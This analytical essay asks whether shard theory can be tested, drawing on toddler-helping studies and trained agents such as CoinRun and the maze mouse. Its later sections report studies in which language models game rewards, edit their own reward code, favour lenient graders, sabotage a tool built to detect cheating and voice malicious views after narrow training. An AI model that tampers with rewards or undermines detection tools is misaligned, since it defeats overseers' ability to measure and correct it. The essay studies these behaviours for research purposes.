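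If reinforcement explains helping, thanks and praise should matter, but Vreden and colleagues did not rate these separately. They describe an earlier comparison of similar communities that comes closer to testing this. In that study, mothers in rural Uganda reported asking, demonstrating and rewarding less than British mothers did, yet their 18-month-olds were more likely to help an adult and did so sooner. More than 85 per cent of the Ugandan mothers expected a child of that age to help, compared with 35 per cent of the British mothers.

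This seems to contradict the prediction that more reward leads to more help. A shard theorist could answer that a child on a farm gets other rewards for fetching water, such as being allowed to join in the work, or relief when an insistent mother stops asking. Either may be true, but if joining in, praise and relief from nagging all count as rewards, hardly any children could be shown to have learned to help without reward, however they were raised.

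In another task, the British children put more objects into the box when their mothers asked, although the rural Ugandan children had given the stranger more unrequested help. If children learn to help strangers by generalizing from being rewarded for helping their mothers, one might expect the group that helped their mothers more to help strangers more too. A defender of shard theory could reply that a request and a dropped cup are very different situations, which again raises the question of how to measure similarity.

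These comparisons also have ordinary weaknesses. The study was not preregistered. An insistent mother may pass on genes that affect helpfulness; the twin studies found that genetic differences account for part of the variation in prosocial behaviour even in very young children. A mother may also ask more of a child who already likes to help.

### A registered study of individual children

In all these studies, shard theorists could have explained the opposite result by changing their assumptions about the history, the similarities or the credit assignment after seeing the data. A registered study would prevent this by fixing all three beforehand. It might follow 400 children from 12 to 18 months of age, a large sample but smaller than that of ManyBabies 4.

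Each family would record two ordinary days a month with cameras and a small microphone. If a child receives twenty small social rewards a day, that makes about 3,600 in those six months, and the recordings would capture about 240 of them. People who knew nothing about the later tests would note every act of help, its circumstances, and whether a smile, thanks or a friendly touch followed within five seconds. If one did, the whole reward would count towards the act of help. This rule for credit assignment is crude, but everyone could apply it the same way.

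The similarity rule could start with three features: the kind of help, whether the other person was a relative or a stranger, and whether that person had asked for help. The similarity between two situations would be the proportion of these features they shared. Suppose Mia has been rewarded 20 times for handing her mother something on request and 10 times for comforting her brother unasked. Leo has been rewarded 10 times for the first kind of help and 20 times for the second. At 18 months, each meets a stranger who has not asked for help.

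| Child | Rewarded for handing things to a parent on request | Rewarded for comforting a sibling unasked | Score for handing a stranger a dropped cup | Score for comforting a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 20 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Leo | 10 | 20 | 10 | 13.3 |

For instance, Mia's score for comforting is 10 × 2/3, or about 6.7, because comforting her brother unasked shares two of the three features with comforting the stranger, and her other rewarded events share none. The study would predict that Leo comforts strangers more than Mia does, relative to how readily each hands over cups. Researchers could test this with several dropped objects and several adults who pretend to be hurt. As in Uganda and Britain, nobody would thank the children during the test.

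A defender might object that the three features shouldn't count equally. The researchers could therefore estimate each feature's weight from the first 200 children and publish the weights before testing the other 200. They would then use each remaining child's recordings to predict the difference between her handing over and her comforting, and correlate these predictions with what the children did. Nearly all toddlers find comforting harder, so the predictions would have to identify which children were unusually good at it.

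The recordings would cover only a sample of each child's life, and a toddler might be tired on the day of the test. Both problems would weaken the measured correlation. Suppose shard theorists predicted a true correlation of at least 0.4, and the recordings and the test each had a reliability of 0.5, where 1 means no measurement error. The expected measured correlation would then be at least 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2. A sample of 200 children gives about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. The researchers could check the reliability of both measures by comparing recordings from different days and repeating the test a week later.

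If the study found a correlation of 0.02, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend only to about 0.16, below the predicted 0.2. If the measures were as reliable as expected, this would refute the claim that children help mainly in situations like those where people have rewarded their help. Shard theorists would have to agree beforehand not to attribute the result to unrecorded events in the first year, or researchers would have to start recording earlier.

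A correlation of 0.2 or more could still have another cause. A boy born with a strong wish to comfort people will comfort his sister often and so get many smiles for it. To check for this, the researchers could toss a coin for each child at 15 months to decide whether the parents should give extra thanks for handing things over or for comforting. If the recordings predicted which kind of help the children gave strangers at 18 months, but the extra thanks did not change it, the children's inclinations would probably have led to the rewards, rather than the other way round.

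## What trained networks show

The recordings in such a study would capture only about one in fifteen of a child's small social rewards. A researcher who trains an artificial neural network can record every reward the network receives, along with all of its input at the time. The researcher also knows how credit assignment works, because it is an equation in the training program, and can retrain the network from the same starting point with one reward changed.

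Networks therefore remove much of the freedom that critics complain about. In the formula for the four children, nobody could dispute the events or the rewards. Even similarity has a counterpart. Each reward slightly changes the network's connection strengths, and this affects its behaviour in every other situation that relies on the same connections. For one small change,

change in tendency in situation c ≈ η × rᵢ × [g(c) · g(cᵢ)]

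Here η is the size of the learning step, rᵢ is the reward in situation cᵢ, and g(c) lists how strongly each connection affects the tendency in situation c. The product in brackets replaces k. It is large if the same connections matter in the same way in both situations, and zero if no connection matters in both. In 2020, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos argued that any network trained in small steps of this kind approximately compares each new situation with its training examples.

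This still leaves shard theory without a rule of similarity. The similarities change throughout training, and calculating them requires the network itself, at which point one could just run the network and see what it does. To make predictions, a shard theorist would need a simpler rule that applies to a description of the training history.

### The coin at the end of the level

In 2022, Team Shard, a research group that included Pope and worked closely with Turner, planned to register shard theory's predictions about artificial agents before testing them. It began with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In the usual version, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so moving right and reaching the end wall are proxies for getting the coin, meaning that they go along with the reward but don't trigger it.

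The team planned to separate the coin from its proxies and see what the agent pursued. The agent might value only coins, a handful of proxies, or all of them. The team wrote that shard theory mostly predicts the last result and is "very nearly falsified" if the agent values only coins.

This was an unusually clear statement of what would count against the theory, but researchers had already done much of the experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a similar result. Its agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent, and the small difference may only mean that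 it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

When a reader asked whether the earlier result was an example of an agent that values a handful of proxies, the team agreed. It admitted that it had not considered the study enough when planning, and it switched to text adventures, from which it expected to learn more. The team's forecast put the theory at little risk, because the published result already made it unlikely that an agent trained this way would value only coins. By the team's own classification, that result was also not the one the theory mainly predicted. A coin was present every time the agent received a reward, yet it hardly influenced where the agent went.

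A defender could say that the agent had a coin-shard too weak to show up in these tests. The team had described how to check this by placing the coin and another proxy in different directions, varying the distances, and seeing whether the agent ever went out of its way for the coin.

Small changes to the training history had large effects. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere.

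These results support the general claim that reinforcement history shapes what an agent pursues, but they are a problem for shard theory's explanation of altruism. In CoinRun, the coin triggers the reward and is usually at the end of the level. In Pope and Turner's story, a child's smile triggers the reward and usually means the child is doing well. Someone who cares about children even when nobody will smile is therefore like the agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level. But the agent did this much less often once the coin was placed elsewhere in 2 per cent of training levels, and children's smiles are often a poor guide to their welfare. A toddler smiles at a fourth biscuit and screams when someone cleans a cut. If people learned as the CoinRun agent did, most of them would end up seeking smiles rather than children's welfare.

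Pope and Turner could answer that people, unlike this agent, have a concept of a child's welfare and think about it when they decide to help, so reward strengthens those thoughts. That is plausible, but then the CoinRun results can't support their account of altruism without an extra assumption about what people think.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Even given the agent's complete training history, shard theory is compatible with either choice, because it has no rule for whether colour or shape makes two objects more alike.

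In the other experiment, the agent received a reward for every chest it opened and needed a key for each one. There were twice as many chests as keys during training. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. This looks like a value that persisted after it stopped being useful. However, the agent was no longer learning during the test, so the experiment can't test Byrnes's objection that further learning would remove such a habit.

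### Diamonds in Minecraft

Team Shard also discussed an earlier observation by Karolis Ramanauskas about an agent that OpenAI had trained to make diamond pickaxes in the video game Minecraft. Making one normally requires a long series of steps, from punching trees for wood to mining diamonds. Ramanauskas gave the agent a stack of diamonds at the start, but it punched trees and made basic tools instead of making diamond pickaxes immediately. One would expect this if the agent had come to value the steps as well as the pickaxe.

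The team acknowledged that the agent had received smaller rewards for the intermediate steps, so they were not merely proxies, and that it was so unskilled that it might just have been flailing. Another problem is that OpenAI had first trained the agent to imitate videos of human players, who usually begin by punching trees. A diamond pickaxe also needs sticks and a crafting table, which are made of wood, so an agent with nothing but diamonds would have to punch trees even if pickaxes were its only goal. The basic tools are better evidence, but an agent that merely copied the usual opening would have made them too.

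### Cheese in a maze

Turner made a more specific forecast in 2022, in the discussion where he conceded that the theory was not yet ready for precise predictions. He imagined an agent trained on mazes where it started on the left and the exit was somewhere on the right. If the exit was red, he expected the agent to develop one tendency to go right and another to go towards red things. In new mazes, he expected it to go towards a red square if it could see one and to go right if there was nothing red. He did not expect it to search for the exit in every context.

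Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project that Turner supervised. They studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that Langosco's team had trained. It controlled a mouse that started in the bottom left of a maze and received a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. Throughout training, the cheese was somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top right corner.

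The researchers then placed the cheese elsewhere and examined about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the top right corner. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would have been right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4 per cent of the time, which avoided a little over a third of the errors. It used the distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the cheese to the decision point, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The mouse was more likely to get the cheese if it was close to the decision point or to the top right corner, as it had been in training.

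The researchers also examined the network's activity about halfway through, which consists of 128 grids of numbers called channels. Eleven of these seemed to track the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the point of decision in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels was often enough to send the mouse towards a chosen part of the maze.

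Turner forecast the results well. The network went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others, and features of the maze helped predict where it would go. The details also fit the idea that a shard is strongest in situations like those in which it was rewarded. Shard theory uses this idea to explain why people do more for a child in front of them.

A rival theory might have predicted the same result. Before publishing the results, Turner asked readers for forecasts in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. One reader, who had heard a little about the findings, expected the mouse to go to cheese within about five squares and otherwise to the top right. Another gave a probability of 0.5 per cent to the network having a single objective. Both reasoned from the training set-up and the type of network, not from shard theory, so the result favours shard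 theory only over the view that training produces an agent with one goal.

Some accounts based on fixed values also survive. In a separate statistical analysis, Grietzer and Turner pointed out that a mouse with fixed values for cheese and corner, and only a preference for getting things sooner, should care about the number of steps to the cheese and not the straight-line distance. The straight-line distance did seem to have its own effect, but they were not confident of this. The two distances are closely related, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance didn't make the predictions worse. They also described a simple set of fixed values that might explain their strongest findings. They doubted it would work but thought it deserved a fair test.

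### Whether capable models outgrow their early habits

One of Team Shard's readers objected that experiments with small agents miss the point, because most machine learning researchers already expected weak agents to follow rough rules of thumb. The reader suggested that if shard theory is false, it will be because models stop pursuing early proxies as they get smarter. Another reader predicted that as the maze network's performance improved, it would simply pursue the cheese instead of following a mixture of habits.

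On AXRP in 2023, Pope predicted that machine learning systems, including more capable ones, would not pursue roughly the same thing in every context. He thought one could perhaps build a system that did, but that it would be useless. His example was a real language model that turned every conversation to a wedding party after researchers trained it too hard to produce positive text.

The word "useless" makes the forecast somewhat harder to falsify, because a system with a single aim might be excluded for not being useful. Testing the forecast also requires a way to tell one aim from many. As Filan pointed out, a model whose single aim is to talk about weddings has to adapt to each conversation, so varied behaviour does not prove varied aims.

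In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of about 500. More capable models gave more consistent answers and were less likely, for example, to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Their choices also fitted a single scale of value better. This is some evidence against the view that a model's values remain a loose collection of habits. But a model can rank outcomes consistently and still value hundreds of different things, as many people do. Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does. Ariba Khan and colleagues found in the same year that models' answers to questions about cultural values varied considerably with the question's format.

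Shard theorists could accept the finding about consistency in any case. Some expect that shards that plan ahead will gain influence over the others, which would make an agent more coherent over time. Proponents of a theory that predicts both a mixture of context-dependent values and a gradual move towards coherence need to specify how much of each to expect at a given level of ability.

Other studies changed a model's training and looked at how far the effects spread. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For instance, it said that AI systems should enslave people. Training on the same kind of code did not have this effect when the user in the examples had requested insecure code for a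 computer security class.

If a shard is active mainly in situations like those in which it formed, training on bad code should mostly have led to more bad code. On that view, it is surprising that the effect spread to questions about the future of humanity. But another experiment suggests that similarity did matter. Models trained to continue lists of numbers with sinister associations gave malicious answers only when the question called for an answer in a similar format.

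In these findings, as in those on children and rewards, what the learner took an act to mean changed what it learned. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid, who had also worked on the maze study, reported a similar pattern with reinforcement learning. They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned reward. As it learned to cheat, it also began to deceive and sabotage. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the tool 12 per cent of the time. If they told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared.

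After the researchers also gave the model ordinary safety training based on conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks that required it to act on its own. Shard theory easily explains this, because the safety training took place in conversations. It could also have explained good behaviour spreading to every task, since the model might have treated both kinds of task as occasions for being helpful. With a network, nobody can explain an awkward result by inventing a forgotten childhood event, but one can still decide after seeing the result which similarities between situations matter.

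### Whether models pursue the reward itself

Pope and Turner's explanation of altruism relies on their inference that the baby with the juice pouch ends up wanting juice, not reward itself. Some critics expect capable models to pursue reward instead. They argue that as a model trains on a wider range of tasks, fewer proxies correlate with reward in all of them, and only reward itself always does. In CoinRun, agents relied less on the proxy when the coin's position varied more, which illustrates the first half of this argument.

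Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such behaviour in 2024. They trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward dishonestly, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It changed the code to increase its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training never did so in 100,000. The researchers had chosen the earlier tasks to encourage this behaviour.

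In August 2025, Mia Taylor and colleagues reported stronger effects after training models on about a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting flaws in how its work was graded. The tasks were harmless, such as writing a short poem. The models later preferred graders who knew less, and when asked to write a rule for calculating their own reward, they wrote one that gave them high scores. However, the models were trained to imitate an assistant that sought high scores, so the study shows that a model can learn to pursue scores in new settings but not that reinforcement normally leads to this.

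Another experiment from that month supports a different part of shard theory. Ariana Azarbal, Turner and colleagues had a model solve problems under instructions that encouraged cheating. They discarded every solution in which it cheated and trained the model on the honest ones, with the instructions removed. Afterwards the model cheated more. The honest solutions included reasoning about ways to cheat, and training seems to have strengthened that reasoning along with the honest result. If reward works this way in people, a boy who helps his sister while thinking about the praise he will get could come to want praise more without caring more about his sister.

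This suggests that whether a learner comes to pursue reward depends on whether it was thinking about reward at the time. Language models can think about reward because they have read about how people train them. A baby knows nothing of her reward circuitry, so Pope and Turner's inference is safer for her than for a language model. But she can see smiles, and the results from trained networks don't establish that she will come to care about anything beyond them.

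### From networks to people

A network can show that a process is possible. The maze study showed that an agent with one simple reward can develop two tendencies directed at different things in its surroundings. This supports Pope and Turner's claim that simple reward circuitry can produce motives directed at the world. It doesn't show that concern for others can arise this way, because the maze contained no other agents, and it certainly doesn't show that this happens in children.

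Language models are a particularly poor substitute for children because they learn from human writing, including countless descriptions of kind and cruel people, before anyone trains them with rewards. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that training a model on bad advice or insecure code strengthened internal patterns that they associated with a "toxic persona". The spread of bad behaviour that Betley and colleagues found may therefore come from activating a character that the model had already learned. A kind language model could similarly be imitating human kindness, in which case its behaviour can't show where human kindness comes from.

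Artificial networks also assign credit by a method the brain may not use. Researchers usually stop a network's learning before testing it, while a person keeps learning from every unrewarded act of help.

These differences weaken the evidence from networks but don't eliminate it. Suppose that a certain network result has a probability of 0.8 if shard theory's account of altruism is true and 0.2 if it is false, provided that networks resemble people in the relevant way. The result would then favour the account by a factor of 4. Suppose also that without this resemblance, the result has a probability of 0.5 whether or not the account is true. For someone who thinks the resemblance is as likely as not, the factor is (0.4 + 0.25) / (0.1 + 0.25), or about 1.9. For someone who gives the resemblance a 20 per cent chance, it is about 1.3.

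Results from trained networks must be discounted equally whether they support the theory or contradict it. Pope counts the resemblance between brains and networks as a success, so he could not dismiss an unfavorable experiment merely because a network is not a brain.

### Training an agent on another's smiles

A better experiment would give networks the kind of reward that Pope and Turner propose for people. A learner and a partner could share a small simulated world. The partner sometimes gets hungry, loses things or gets stuck behind a door, and it smiles briefly when someone solves the problem. The learner is rewarded when it finds food for itself and when it sees a smile. It has no prior training on human writing, and it learns to predict what it will see next so that it can build a world model.

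Researchers could train 100 networks in each of four groups:

- The first group helps the partner from close by and sees its smiles face to face.
- The second operates doors and food hatches from a distance and sees the smiles on a screen.
- The third sees just as many smiles, but at random moments that have nothing to do with helping.
- The fourth receives no reward from smiles at all. If Millidge is right that empathy is a by-product of learning about one's own rewards, these networks should still help to some extent.

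The researchers would then stop all learning and test the networks in unfamiliar rooms, where the learner can help its partner only by giving up some of its food. They would measure how much it gives up. In most tests the partner would wear a mask, so that helping could not produce a visible smile. In other tests, making the partner smile would conflict with the partner's welfare.

| Test | If the learner values the partner's welfare | If the learner values smiles |
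|---|---|---|
| A masked partner is stuck behind a door | Opens the door | Looks for its own food |
| A smile is painted on one wall, and a masked partner is stuck on the other side of the room | Goes to the partner | Goes to the painted smile |
| The partner smiles constantly while it is stuck | Opens the door | Stays and watches |

Pope and Turner's account implies that the first two groups will help a masked partner more than the third, and that help will fall more steeply with distance in the first group than in the second. Suppose the researchers score help from 0 to 100, and the fall from near to far varies between networks with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the difference between these two groups is then about 2.8 points, so the experiment would easily detect a difference of 10 points.

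Researchers could avoid choosing the similarity afterwards by measuring it with an unrelated habit. They might reward some of the networks for pressing a button when the partner is close, then see how readily those networks press it when the partner appears only on the screen. This would give a value of k for each network. Before running any of the tests, researchers could use that value to predict how well the network's helping carries over.

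The design can also address the problem CoinRun raised. In some versions, the partner's smiles would not match its welfare in 2 or 20 per cent of the training episodes. The partner might smile at food that makes it ill, or fail to smile after the learner treats an injury. If these exceptions turned the learners into smile-seekers, Pope and Turner would have to explain why the far more common exceptions in childhood don't have the same effect on people.

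Testing Byrnes's objection would take a longer experiment, in which some networks kept learning alongside a partner that always wore a mask. Byrnes would expect their help to decline, while Pope and Turner's account is right only if the help lasts, or at least recovers quickly after an occasional smile. Researchers would have to fix the number of unrewarded acts beforehand, because almost any habit lasts for a while.

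Repeating the experiment with networks 10 and 100 times as large would show whether more capable learners keep the concern or pursue smiles instead. If the largest networks in the first two groups helped masked partners and ignored painted smiles, that would be the first evidence that a reward as crude as a smile detector can produce something like concern for another. Researchers would still need to look for the same pattern in children. If no group helped masked partners more than the third group did at any network size, Pope and Turner could reply that brains assign credit better than networks do, but they would need neuroscientific evidence for that.
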